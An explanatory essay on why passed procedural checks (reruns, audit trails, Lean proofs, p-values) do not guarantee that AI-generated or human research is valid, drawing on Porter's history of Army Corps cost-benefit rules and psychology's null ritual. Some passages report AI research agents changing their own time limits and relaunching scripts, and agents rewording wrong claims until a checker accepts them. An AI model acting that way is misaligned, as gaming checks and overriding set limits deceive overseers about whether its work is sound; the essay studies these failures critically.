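# When procedural safeguards on AI-assisted research are mistaken for guarantees of validity

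## What a passed check establishes and what it leaves open

A procedural safeguard on research is a rule, check, record or sign-off that governs how people conduct or report a study. Examples include statistical thresholds that results must meet, signed laboratory notebooks, journal policies that require authors to share their code, and preregistration, in which researchers file a time-stamped analysis plan before they collect or examine the data. These safeguards exist largely because nobody can redo every study they rely on, but readers can at least ask whether the researchers followed a sensible procedure.

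The question has become more practical since AI systems began to produce research in bulk. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts. About 42% of the main results came with versions for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) expect that if this rate continues, software will do most of whatever checking gets done, and AI agents will increasingly run that software. In other sciences, AI research agents plan studies, run analyses and write up the results with little human help, and some supply rerunnable code and detailed logs with the paper. Readers therefore often see a claim alongside a list of checks it passed, and have to decide how strongly those checks support it.

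Process assurance is evidence that someone followed a stated procedure, such as code that reruns, automated tests that pass, or a log with no gaps. Substantive correctness means that the research claim is true as stated. An audit trail is the record of the data, code, model versions, actions and approvals that led to a result. Even a complete audit trail provides only process assurance, because a team can document every step and still reach a false conclusion.

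Process assurance also varies widely in strength. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has authors confirm on a checklist that they disclosed training details, error bars and computing resources. As *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out, an author who fabricated the results could tick "yes" on every line. A rerun of the code by someone else is much better evidence, but many systems are released without everything a rerun needs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable systems for automated research. Of these, 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) or the execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

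### Reproducible, replicable, valid

Computational reproducibility means getting the same numbers from the same data and code. Replicability means getting a consistent result from new data collected to answer the same question. Both definitions follow the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Validity is separate from both and means that the design, measurements and analysis support the author's conclusion.

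A hypothetical study can have the first of these properties and lack the others. A team wants to know whether a revision app raises pupils' marks in mathematics. Using one school's exam results, they compare the 200 pupils who used the app with the 200 who did not, find that users scored six points higher, and conclude that the app raises marks by six points. They post the data and script, and anyone who runs the script gets the same result. But the school's maths club had promoted the app, so most users were already good at maths. The app did nothing for them, so the conclusion is invalid. A second team then gives the app to randomly chosen classes at another school and finds no difference, so the result does not replicate either.

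Nothing in the posted script is wrong. Leek and Peng (2015), in *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong*, pointed out that in research done by people, a reproducible analysis can still suffer from omitted variables (here, membership of the maths club), poor design or missing data. They compared bad analysis to a disease that reproducibility helps referees and other scientists diagnose sooner but does not prevent. In the app study, a sceptic could find the problem only if the posted data file had a column for club membership or earlier marks. The National Academies also mention that if nobody notices an error in the code, every rerun repeats it.

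Replication is a better test of whether a finding is true, but it can also mislead. If the second team had copied the original design, including the maths club, it would probably have found a similar gap. The National Academies illustrate this with arrows clustered tightly in the outer ring of an archery target. Someone who does not know where the bull's eye is cannot tell from the tight clustering whether the shots were accurate. Similarly, repeated measurements may agree because they share a bias.

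Researchers use these two terms inconsistently. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computer science, adopted definitions that swap them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the data is "correctly analyzed", a standard that the app study would arguably fail. The narrow sense is more useful for working out what a rerun establishes, because it does not require the analysis to be correct.

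A US-funded programme called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) has measured how far these properties diverge in social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to recompute the results of 143 papers and got at least approximately the original numbers for 73.5% of them. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims and found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original for 55.1%. The samples differ, so the gap between these rates proves little.

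The better evidence comes from *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), which compared reproducibility, replicability and robustness to see whether success on one test goes with success on another. Robustness means getting a similar result when analysts apply other reasonable methods to the same data. The three pairwise correlations were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably distorted, because the programme chose claims for robustness testing partly on whether they had reproduced. Economics had nearly the highest reproducibility estimate of any field (0.70) and the lowest replicability estimate (0.43). Education had the lowest reproducibility (0.25) and the highest replicability (0.63), although the confidence interval for its replicability runs from 0.32 to 0.86, so the ranking of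 fields could easily change. Still, reproducibility was little help in predicting replicability in this sample.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues distinguish three objects to explain how a sound check can still fail to test the author's claim. The claim is whatever the author asserts, in a sentence, a formula or a table. The artefact is what runs, such as a formal theorem, a script for a statistical test or a simulation. The verdict is what the tool reports, such as "proof accepted", "p < 0.05" or "converged".

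A well-tested tool gives reliable results for the input it receives. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. If a statistics package returns an estimate, that is the estimate for the data and model it received. But someone, now often an AI system, has to translate the paper's claim into that input, and the tool doesn't check the translation. A script may use a different subset of the data from the one the paper describes, run a different test, or leave out a correction, in which case the result is still correct for the script but doesn't test the claim as written.

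In one example, Eigner and colleagues used three mathematical tools to check the sentence "The largest value of f(x) = x e^(−x) on [0, ∞) is 0.37." The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.36788, so the sentence is false if the writer meant exactly 0.37 and true if the writer was rounding to two decimals. Lean and the Wolfram Language each refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB was inconclusive on both. More computation would not show which reading the writer intended. Eigner and colleagues therefore add a fidelity audit, which separately compares each artefact with the claim, and leave the choice between readings to a person.

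Adding more tools does not close this gap. Matching results from two statistics packages are good evidence that both carried out the analysis plan correctly, but they do not show "that the plan is the right analysis", as Eigner and colleagues put it. Two AI systems that misread a sentence in the same way will also agree. The fact that code runs is even weaker evidence, because generated code may run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm (*AI for Auto-Research*, 2026).

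Some evaluators have tried to check the method as well as the result. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), a large language model judges whether an AI agent has reproduced a result. It gives no credit for a matching number if the method was invalid for that target or if the agent's report leaves the method unclear. This is an improvement on comparing numbers alone. But the judge works from the agent's report and a list of targets. It doesn't inspect the complete code or rerun the analysis, so its verdict depends on the report describing the computation accurately.

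### From the dataset to the world

If a theorem's formal statement matches the author's and the proof is valid, the theorem is true. An empirical claim also requires an inference from the dataset to the world, even when the dataset has been analysed faithfully.

The app study's script correctly computes that pupils in this dataset who used the app scored six points higher, but this doesn't establish that the app raises marks. For that, a reader has to know how pupils came to use the app, whether the exam measures what it should, and whether other schools resemble this one, none of which is in the script. Eigner and colleagues accept this limit for their own framework, since finding out whether a model describes the real system still requires validating it against data. Miske and colleagues likewise begin with the questions that sceptical readers ask, such as whether the design justifies the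 conclusions and whether the findings will generalise, and then turn to the narrower question of whether recomputing gives the same numbers.

A more detailed map of where things go wrong comes from software engineering. Twist, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science*, describe a Scientific Assurance Chain of six stages that lead from a question to a conclusion, and give a documented failure of an AI system at each:

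- Intent is the scientific question with its assumptions. Google's AI co-scientist generated plausible hypotheses that did not always address the question it had received.
- Experimental design fixes the methods, datasets, controls and measures. In work called AutoMat, an AI system reached the target accuracy of about 0.89, but on a different evaluation subset and by a different procedure from the intended one.
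- Implementation turns the design into software. In EXP-Bench, reconstructed experiments kept the broad goal of the original but included invalid operations.
- Execution is the running of the experiment. Agents in The AI Scientist, a system that goes from research idea to finished paper, relaunched scripts and changed their own time limits.
- Evidence is the resulting observations. Multimodal systems, which handle images as well as text, made substantial errors when they read numbers off scientific figures.
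- Claim is the interpretation. In a particle-physics study, agents gave explanations that contradicted their own numerical results.

Twist and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common such failures are. They call a failure loud if it shows itself, as a crash does, and silent if the workflow finishes normally while the procedure, the evidence or the claim is wrong. A list of passed checks can hide the silent kind.

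Checking all six stages is not enough, because a check on one stage normally takes the output of the previous stage as given. Twist and colleagues say that at each transition, the assumptions and constraints of one stage must survive the translation into the next. In the app study, the question was whether the app raises marks, which is a causal question. The design compared users with non-users, which is a good way to describe a difference. The code implemented that design correctly, the run finished without errors, and the conclusion accurately reported a real six-point gap. A reviewer who checked each stage on its own terms could pass all of them. Yet the causal part of the question was dropped at the design stage and reappeared in the conclusion without support.

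Even within the record of a single run, different checks catch different faults. *XScientist* (2026), which proposes a protocol for recording long automated research projects, tested four kinds of check against six predefined classes of fault. The data-format check reliably rejected one class, the structure check four, the file-integrity check three, and re-execution of the run two. Together they covered all six, and none rejected an intact record. The combined protocol performed well, but re-execution did too poorly to justify the habit of treating a successful rerun as the main test. According to the paper, these outcomes do not estimate scientific validity.

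### How much a pass is worth

A check's likelihood ratio is the share of correct claims that pass it divided by the share of incorrect claims that pass it. The odds that a passed claim is correct are the odds before the check multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 claims are correct, and 95% of the correct ones (475) pass the check. If 10% of the incorrect claims (50) also pass, 475 of the 525 passed claims are correct, or about 90%. If 80% of the incorrect claims (400) pass, the share falls to 475 of 875, or about 54%. If 95% of the incorrect claims pass, the share is 50%, the same as before the check.

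| Incorrect claims that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passed claim is correct | Chance that a failed claim is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 90% | 5% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |
| 95% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The check does equally well on correct claims in every row, so how much a pass establishes depends on how many incorrect claims also get through. A reader who sees only a list of passes can't tell how many did.

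A check can end up in the lower rows of the table because it never tested the relevant thing. Posted code reruns about as well for false conclusions as for true ones, so a rerun does little to distinguish valid designs from invalid ones, even if it detects made-up numbers well. A check can also move to a lower row because authors revise their work until it passes. *OmniScientist* (2026), an AI research system, is designed to work this way. When one of its coded checks rejects a piece of work, the system sends the reason back to the agent, and the stage continues until the check accepts the work or the agent runs out of steps.

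Whether revising after a failed check does harm depends on what the agent changes. If it drops a finding that its own analysis did not support, the remaining claims are better. Over 36 runs, about two thirds of the rejections in *OmniScientist* concerned drafts that presented a non-significant analysis as a finding, a fault worth catching. If the agent instead rewords a wrong claim until it passes the check, the claim is still wrong but now has a pass. Eigner and colleagues describe the same danger in mathematics, where an AI system that revises its translation until Lean accepts it gets as much reward for replacing the author's argument as for translating it. In the extreme case, every incorrect claim that can be reworded passes as often as a correct one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass carries no information.

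The chance that a passed claim is correct also depends on the share of claims that were correct before the check. If only one in ten of 1,000 claims is correct, the good check from the top row passes 95 correct claims and 90 incorrect ones, so a passed claim is correct about 51% of the time. If AI agents make it easy to try out large numbers of unlikely ideas, a claim that passes the same check will be less likely to be correct than before.

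Researchers usually don't know these rates. Measuring them requires a set of claims already known to be true or false, and Eigner and colleagues say they have not yet tested their own tools this way. The calculation is still useful because it shows what it means to trust a check too much. Unwarranted credibility is confidence in a claim beyond what the evidence, including the passed check, supports. In the example, that is any confidence above the figure in the third column. A reader who is 90% sure of a claim because it passed the check in the middle row is overconfident by 36 percentage points.

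This can happen to institutions as well as individual readers. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) described the growth of auditing in public administration and argued that the new expectations of audits "live uneasily with their operational capabilities". The ideal of mechanical objectivity, that fixed rules should produce results without personal judgement, can make this gap harder to see because, under that ideal, following the rule is supposed to be enough. The question for any safeguard, whether a government rule or a piece of software, is therefore when it raises confidence more than it raises the chance of being right.

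A safeguard can also be valuable when passing it is weak evidence that a claim is valid. The likelihood ratio describes what a reader should think when the check passes, but an open audit trail may let somebody find an error later that might otherwise go unnoticed. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that SCORE's analysts could at least approximately reproduce 91% of papers when they had both the original data and the code, compared with 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

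### Failed and missing checks

That 38% also illustrates why a failed or missing check does not prove that a claim is false. Rebuilding a dataset from census files is hard, and many of the mismatches may come from the rebuilding. Miske and colleagues counted seven papers as reproducibility failures because the analysts found the material insufficient to assess them, for instance because the data were incomplete or the code was unusable. Those failures are fair criticism of the record-keeping but very weak evidence about the findings. Similarly, the National Academies note that a single failed replication with new data does not conclusively refute a claim, since the cause may be an unrecognised difference between the studies or variability in the thing under study.

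The last column of the table shows how much a failure should count. A claim that fails the good check has only a 5% chance of being correct, so the failure is strong evidence against it. With the middling check the chance is 20%, and with the useless one it is still 50%.

Interpreting a missing check takes even more care, because the reason it is missing matters. SCORE looked for the data behind 600 papers and found them available for only 24%. If authors who withhold data are wrong more often than others, readers should lower their confidence in those authors' claims somewhat, but they have no reason to do so if the files were merely lost.

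## Cost-benefit rules at the US Army Corps of Engineers

Cost-benefit analysis compares the expected gains from a project, valued in money, with its expected cost. In the United States, the engineers who planned dams, levees and waterways made it a government routine before academic economists took much part. The historian Theodore Porter describes this in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), mainly in the chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, which focuses on the Army Corps of Engineers, the agency responsible for flood control and navigation. Porter argues that the Corps and its rivals adopted uniform methods because powerful outsiders had stopped taking their figures on trust.

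Early in the twentieth century, Congress usually accepted the Corps's numbers on the agency's authority, so the engineers had little need for uniform methods. The committees that supervised them had little reason to look closely at the numbers. According to *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter 1996), these committees were full of congressmen who wanted projects for their own districts.

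The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed the federal government to take part in a flood-control project only if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the estimated costs. The Corps had to find a benefit-cost ratio above one before Congress could authorise construction. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes Porter's description of the Act as a heroic effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits". But the Act did not define a benefit or explain how to measure one.

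Porter thinks the law changed little at first. The new spending on water projects mattered as much as the law, because it attracted opponents who attacked the Corps' figures. Electricity companies disliked public dams that generated power, and argued that the Corps exaggerated the benefits by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railways, which competed with barges, sent representatives to congressional hearings, where they made the Corps explain its sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. As Resources' *waterway criteria* explains, navigation benefits are roughly the tonnage carried multiplied by the saving per ton, so a generous forecast of either raises the benefit-cost ratio. The railways and utilities won few of these disputes, but after such questioning the Corps found it much harder to defend its figures as a matter of professional discretion.

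### The Kings River dispute

The Corps faced tougher opponents inside the government. The Bureau of Reclamation, part of the Interior Department, built irrigation dams in the dry western states. A large dam can both hold back floods and store water for farms, so the two agencies could claim the same site, as they did on the Kings River in California's Central Valley. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reconstructed the dispute decades later in *United States of America v. Tulare Lake Canal Company* (1976).

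Farmers along the river already had canals and rights to nearly all the water. They lacked flood protection and a steady flow in dry months, and a dam at Pine Flat would provide both. They cared which agency ran the dam because of land law. Under the reclamation laws, an owner with more than 160 acres could get project water for the excess land only by agreeing to sell that land, at a price that left out any value the project had added. Owners in the area held more than 280,000 acres above the limit. The Roosevelt administration wanted to enforce the limit to spread the federal subsidy and make room for family farms. The main association of water users eventually said it would rather have no dam than a Bureau dam.

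In 1940 the Corps and the Bureau sent Congress plans for similar dams. President Roosevelt judged the project "dominantly an irrigation undertaking" and proposed a general rule that the Corps should build projects in which flood control or navigation was dominant, and the Bureau those in which irrigation was. An obvious way to apply the rule was to compare the estimated benefits. Porter writes that the agencies' different methods inevitably led to contradictory results, and their amounts did differ. The Corps put the irrigation benefits at $995,000 a year and the Bureau at $1,255,000. But according to the Ninth Circuit, both agencies predicted that irrigation and flood-control benefits would be about equal, so their estimates did not settle which of them should build the dam under Roosevelt's rule.

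Both sides then argued from the dominant-interest test. The landowners urged Congress to adopt it and to recognise that flood control was dominant. The Bureau's commissioner objected to judging dominance by the money allocated to each purpose, because the reclamation programme also aimed to settle and develop the country. In 1944 Congress gave the dam to the Corps but applied the reclamation laws, including the 160-acre limit, to the irrigation water it would store.

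Four years later the Corps valued irrigation at $3,382,000 a year, more than three times its first figure, and flood control at $2,126,000. Irrigation made up 61% of the two combined, so under Roosevelt's rule the Bureau should have built the dam. Some of the increase may be due to inflation, because farm prices had risen steeply since 1940 and the Corps valued benefits at current prices. But inflation alone doesn't obviously explain why the relative value of the two purposes changed.

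*In Numbers We Trust*, Ravetz's (1997) review of Porter's book, describes small and large farmers as the competing interests that manipulated the two agencies' analyses. Better estimates would probably not have ended the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about who should own the farmland.

### What the Green Book settled

In 1946 the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee appointed a subcommittee to work out common methods. The subcommittee first compared the agencies' existing practices and found basic differences in which effects they counted, how they measured them, and how fully they measured costs compared with benefits. The committee published the subcommittee's conclusions in 1950 as *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects*, better known as the Green Book.

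The interest rate shows how much these differences could matter. Agencies had to convert benefits that varied from year to year into a single annual average, and a higher rate gives less weight to later years. In 1950 the Corps generally used 4 to 5% for this and the Bureau 2.5%. A hypothetical project costs the equivalent of $750,000 a year over 50 years and yields nothing for the first 20 years, then $2 million a year for the remaining 30. At 2.5%, the average annual benefit is about $900,000 and the ratio is 1.2, so the project passes. At 5%, the average is about $635,000 and the ratio is 0.85, so it fails, although both calculations follow the 1936 Act.

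The agencies also valued benefits at different prices. The Corps used prices at the time of the analysis, while the Bureau used its estimate of average prices over the project's life, which in 1950 was the 1939 to 1944 price level.

The Green Book recommended common standards for prices, interest rates and the number of years to count. It also advised planners to maximise the surplus of benefits over costs, because the ratio of benefits to costs can favour a project with a smaller surplus. Suppose a small dam costs $10 million and yields $20 million in benefits, while a larger version costs $30 million and yields $45 million. The small dam has the better ratio (2 against 1.5), but the larger one produces a surplus of $15 million instead of $10 million.

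| Question | What the Green Book fixed | What analysts still had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| What to compare | The economy with the project and without it | What would happen without the project |
| How large to build | The size with the largest surplus, with each separable part covering its own cost | The likely benefits of each version |
| Other ways to meet the need | The project must be more economical than any alternative it would displace | Which alternatives were realistic |
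| What to build first | Rank projects by how efficiently they use resources | Whether other aims, such as national defence, should come first |

The subcommittee acknowledged that it had outlined its principles "in general terms only", and the parent committee adopted the report only as a basis for the agencies to consider. Its purpose was only to find out whether a project would make effective use of land, labour and materials. Who owned the irrigated farms, the main issue at Kings River, was a separate question.

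Congress held to the threshold more firmly than the methods behind it justified. *Waterway criteria* describes a benefit-cost ratio of one or more as having "attained the authority of dogma", although the Corps began in 1960 to correct built-in biases in its evaluations. The choice of interest rate still affects which projects go ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2016) describes projects that Congress had authorised but whose construction funding was uncertain because they fell short of the executive branch's threshold at a 7% rate. In an oral history for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, a veteran of both agencies doubted that later refinements had improved the results: "The sophistication makes it appear like we are getting better answers."

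### Why distrust leads to rules

Porter's explanation for all this standardising can be set out in four steps:

1. Officials whose decisions meet opposition have to persuade people outside their own profession. The Corps could once rely on friendly committees, but by about 1940 it had to answer railways, utilities and other agencies.
2. Outsiders find it hard to tell sound judgement from bias. Jensen, Rouquier and Croissant (2018), in *Testing bibliometric indicators by their prediction of scientists promotions*, use this point to explain why administrators are tempted to promote scientists on citation measures instead of the opinions of expert committees.
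3. Outsiders can more easily check whether someone followed a published rule. They don't need to know whether a dam is a good idea to notice that an engineer used the wrong interest rate.
4. Experts with enough standing can refuse to bind themselves to rules, and weaker ones can't.

He concludes that organizations adopt fixed rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. The rules therefore meet a demand for accountability more than for accuracy.

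Porter supports the last step by comparing professions. Actuaries in nineteenth-century Britain and state engineers in France successfully resisted similar pressure to replace judgement with rules. Hagendijk, in a review of the book and its reception, notes that Porter credits the French engineers' success to their position as an elite within a centralised state. American accountants were less secure. In the 1920s and 1930s some of their leaders argued that numbers alone often mislead and need expert interpretation, but regulators worried about investor confidence and imposed standard categories. Porter selected these few cases, so they make the explanation plausible but do not establish a general law. The timing at the Corps also supports the explanation, since the engineers spelled out their methods mainly after opponents had challenged them.

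Even if Porter is right about why the agencies adopted these rules, the rules may also have made the figures more accurate. The utilities had a commercial motive for pointing out daily variation in electricity demand, but a good estimate would account for it. Rules also require judgement. Someone still has to forecast the freight, and a compulsory calculation gives more people a reason to argue about the forecast. Porter accepts much of this, writing that rules never enforce themselves and that accountants' apparently routine work conceals many acts of judgement.

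Porter also credits rules with promoting fairness. In Florin and Porter's interview, *the greatest number*, he says that rule-bound rigour "enforces a kind of equality", because nobody can get special treatment. His example is a welfare system in which a few officials decide who receives help by their own sense of need. They may well favour people close to them, even if they mean no harm.

The rules also stopped or delayed some projects. According to *Introduction to Benefit–Cost Volume* (2007), Porter found that the Corps was highly successful in reducing wasteful spending. In the Central Valley around 1950, planners estimated that the remaining flood-control works would cost $270 million and bring benefits worth only 80% of that, so they deferred construction until local growth raised the benefits. The overall savings are difficult to estimate because nobody knows what Congress would have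 built without the requirement. Planners could also resubmit a rejected project with a more optimistic forecast.

### Mechanical objectivity and trained judgement

Porter calls this reliance on fixed rules mechanical objectivity. A calculation is objective in this sense if any two competent people who follow the rules get the same figure, whether or not the figure is correct.

The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison use the same term differently. Their book *Objectivity* (2007) is about scientific atlases, collections of images that teach researchers what to look for in plants, skulls or snowflakes. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) summarises their account of early atlas makers, who chose and idealised their specimens, an approach Daston and Galison call truth-to-nature. From the mid-nineteenth century, many scientists preferred photography and other mechanical methods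 that kept their own preferences out of the images. The British physicist Arthur Worthington, for example, had drawn the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical, but his photographs in the 1890s showed him how irregular they were.

Worthington's expectations had misled him, and using a camera protected him from them. Daston and Galison are concerned with this kind of danger, which even a scientist working alone would have reason to guard against. Porter is more concerned with officials who have to satisfy suspicious outsiders, so the rules he describes depend on there being an audience.

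Photographs created a new difficulty because they recorded every incidental detail of a specimen and left readers to work out which features mattered. In the twentieth century, atlas makers increasingly relied on what Daston and Galison call trained judgement. Experienced specialists interpreted images such as X-rays or brain-wave recordings and taught others to recognise the same patterns. Specialists can compare their readings and correct one another, so this was not a return to personal taste. But an outsider can't verify a reading by following a list of steps, which makes trained judgement hard to defend to people who distrust the expert.

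### Work that suits the auditor

Experts who have to satisfy an outside check may also change their work. Porter describes a mild version of this in financial auditing. Legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading, yet auditors keep to the standard figures and rarely publish an opinion on whether a company is sound. An unfavourable opinion is awkward when the company is the client, and a favourable one that proves wrong can lead to lawsuits.

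In *The Audit Society*, Power argues more broadly that auditors can seldom inspect all of an organisation's work, so they look at its records and internal controls. To pass, the organisation has to produce things an auditor can examine, such as written objectives, performance measures and signed forms. Sometimes staff keep this paperwork separate from their work and carry on much as before, which Power calls decoupling. A passed audit is then weak evidence about the work. In other cases the measures change what people do, which he calls colonisation. Academics, for example, choose projects that will produce countable publications before the next assessment. The audit may then accurately describe work that people have changed to suit it. Porter notices something similar in the social sciences, where researchers sometimes narrowed their subject matter to suit statistical methods. He regards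 the insistence on significance tests as partly a gesture towards public accountability.

Power's argument is hard to test. Much of his evidence comes from Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, when governments were also restraining budgets and introducing competition into public services, and those changes could also have affected how people worked. Judging whether auditing did more harm than good would also require knowing how much waste and fraud it prevented, which is hard to measure because deterred fraud leaves no record.

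### Spending decisions and hypotheses

At the Corps, procedure gained authority because it gave people who distrusted one another a common set of figures to argue about, and because it let officials defend a choice without asking anyone to rely on their judgement. Porter, quoted by Jensen and colleagues, calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Neither advantage depended on the figures being accurate. Readers of AI-generated research who cannot evaluate the work themselves, but can see whether it followed a procedure, are in a similar position to Congress. The harder it is for them to tell whether the procedure works, the more they may rely on it.

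The Corps was making spending decisions, not testing hypotheses. Its estimates of floods and freight could be right or wrong, but no calculation could establish whether the Kings River valley ought to have family farms or large estates. A uniform rule was useful even when the estimates were rough, because it treated districts alike and let Congress reach a decision. A research claim is true or false whatever procedure people agree on, so treating every paper alike doesn't make its conclusions correct. Researchers can also often repeat an experiment, but nobody could observe how the Kings River valley would develop both with and without the dam.

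## The significance test in psychology

Psychologists adopted a fixed rule for judging research claims. In the 1950s and 1960s, editors of leading psychology journals began to expect a statistical test in every experimental paper, and treated a p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05 as a sign of good work. Researchers have since measured how well people understood the test and how often significant findings replicated.

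### What p < 0.05 means

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that a treatment makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose researchers randomly assign pupils to use a revision app or to revise as usual, and the app group scores two points higher, with p = 0.03. If the app did nothing, and the test's other assumptions held, chance alone would produce a gap of two points or more, in either direction, in about 3% of such trials.

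The p-value is a probability of data, given a hypothesis. It is not the probability that the app is useless, which depends partly on how plausible the app was to begin with. It doesn't measure the size of the effect either, since with enough pupils even a gap of a tenth of a point can be significant. A p-value above 0.05 may mean only that the study was too small. A study's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect exists.

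A significant finding can easily be more likely to be false than true. Suppose psychologists test 2,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their studies have 50% power. (The psychologist Jacob Cohen reported in 1962 that experiments in one major journal had about this much power to detect medium-sized effects.) They will detect 50 of the 100 real effects. They will also get significant results for 95 of the 1,900 false hypotheses, or 5%. Only 50 of the 145 significant findings, or 34%, are correct. If half of the 2,000 hypotheses had been true, the figure would have been 500 out of 550, or 91%.

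The likelihood ratio is 10 in both cases, so the test is a fairly good check. But a reader who knows only that a finding passed the test can't tell whether its chance of being correct is nearer 34% or 91%. Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch (2004), in *The Null Ritual*, give a more extreme example from HIV screening. Among people in no known risk group, about 1 in 10,000 is infected, and the test gives a false positive for about 1 in 10,000 of the uninfected. Screening 10,000 people produces about one true positive and one false one. A positive result has a p-value of 0.0001 under the null hypothesis of no infection, yet the chance that the person is infected is only about 50%.

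### How the test became a routine

The rule that psychologists learned combined two theories whose founders disagreed. In 1935, the British statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that experimenters use 5% as a standard significance level and ignore results that failed to reach it. By 1956 he had changed his mind. He called a fixed level "absurdly academic" and wanted researchers to report the exact p-value and judge each case in light of their other evidence.

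Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a method for making decisions with known error rates. In their theory, a researcher states two competing hypotheses before the experiment, decides how often they can accept wrongly rejecting each one, and chooses the sample size accordingly. The result determines which hypothesis to act on. If the researcher has set the threshold at 10%, p = 0.06 and p = 0.001 lead to the same decision. Fisher thought this suited quality control in factories, where people repeat the same test many times, but not science.

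According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, textbook writers in psychology merged the two theories and rarely mentioned that their founders had disagreed. Students learned to use a fixed threshold, but not to state a second hypothesis or calculate power. Some textbooks also claimed more for the test than either theory supported. J. P. Guilford's textbook, first published in 1942 and probably the most widely read of its decade, suggested that the test would show whether a hypothesis was "probably correct". William Hays included a chapter in his textbook on Bayesian statistics, which does assign probabilities to hypotheses, but dropped it from later editions. He told Gigerenzer that his publisher had wanted a cookbook with a single recipe.

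Journal editors enforced the convention. Arthur Melton, who edited the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, made significance testing a condition of acceptance and took small p-values as the mark of an excellent experiment. B. F. Skinner's followers, whose experiments didn't fit this format, started their own journal in 1958. In its 1974 publication manual, the American Psychological Association told authors to treat the results section "like an income tax return" and to attribute to chance any results that narrowly missed the threshold.

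Gigerenzer calls the resulting practice the null ritual, and describes it in three steps:

1. Set up a null hypothesis of no difference, without working out what your own hypothesis predicts.
2. If the result is significant at 5%, reject the null hypothesis and accept your own.
3. Always do this.

A uniform rule was attractive because editors could apply it to a manuscript on any subject without deciding whether the theory was plausible, and authors knew in advance what they had to produce. This is another case of mechanical objectivity, which has real merits. Gelman and Hennig (2015) note in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* that generally accepted rules make results depend less on the researcher's personality, although a rule may not suit the case at hand. Gigerenzer and colleagues put more weight on emotion. They suggest that researchers want to know how probable their hypothesis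 is and fear sanctions from editors and advisers, so they read the answer they want into the p-value. Gigerenzer and colleagues present this as an analogy with Freud's theory of unconscious conflict and have not tested it as an explanation.

Routine significance testing can lead to a wrong conclusion. In 1978 two psychologists asked five- and six-year-olds to judge the joint area of two rectangles, to find out whether children add height and width or multiply them. The psychologists treated adding as the null hypothesis, got a non-significant result and concluded that the children were adding. But Gigerenzer and a colleague worked out what each rule predicted and found that the children's ratings were closer to multiplying. The ratings were so noisy that the experiments had less than a 10% chance of detecting multiplication.

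Psychologists could have found this problem by calculating power, but few did. Gigerenzer and Peter Sedlmeier examined the journal Cohen had studied 24 years earlier and found that only 2 of 64 researchers mentioned power and that average power had fallen.

### How people read a passed test

In 1986 the British psychologist Michael Oakes published a test of what psychologists thought a significant result meant. He gave 70 academic psychologists a scenario in which a researcher compares treatment and control groups of 20 subjects each and gets p = 0.01. He asked them to mark six statements about the result as true or false. All six were false, but 97% accepted at least one, and on average they accepted about 2.5.

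In *Misinterpretations of Significance*, Haller and Krauss (2002) gave the same questions to people at six German universities: 44 psychology students who had passed at least one statistics course, 39 professors and lecturers who did not teach statistics, and 30 statistics teachers. Every student accepted at least one false statement, as did 90% of the professors and lecturers and 80% of the statistics teachers. The table gives the percentage of each group that marked each statement as true.

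| False statement about p = 0.01 | Students | Professors and lecturers | Statistics teachers | Oakes's psychologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The null hypothesis is absolutely disproved | 34 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| You have found the probability that the null hypothesis is true | 32 | 26 | 17 | 36 |
| The experimental hypothesis is absolutely proved | 20 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| You can deduce the probability that the experimental hypothesis is true | 59 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
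| If you reject the null hypothesis, you know the probability that you are wrong | 68 | 67 | 73 | 86 |
| 99% of repeated experiments would give a significant result | 41 | 49 | 37 | 60 |

Few of the psychologists Oakes surveyed thought that p = 0.01 was a literal guarantee, absolutely proving or disproving a hypothesis. More often, they thought the p-value gave the probability of being right, a mistaken belief that is easier to hold because it sounds cautious.

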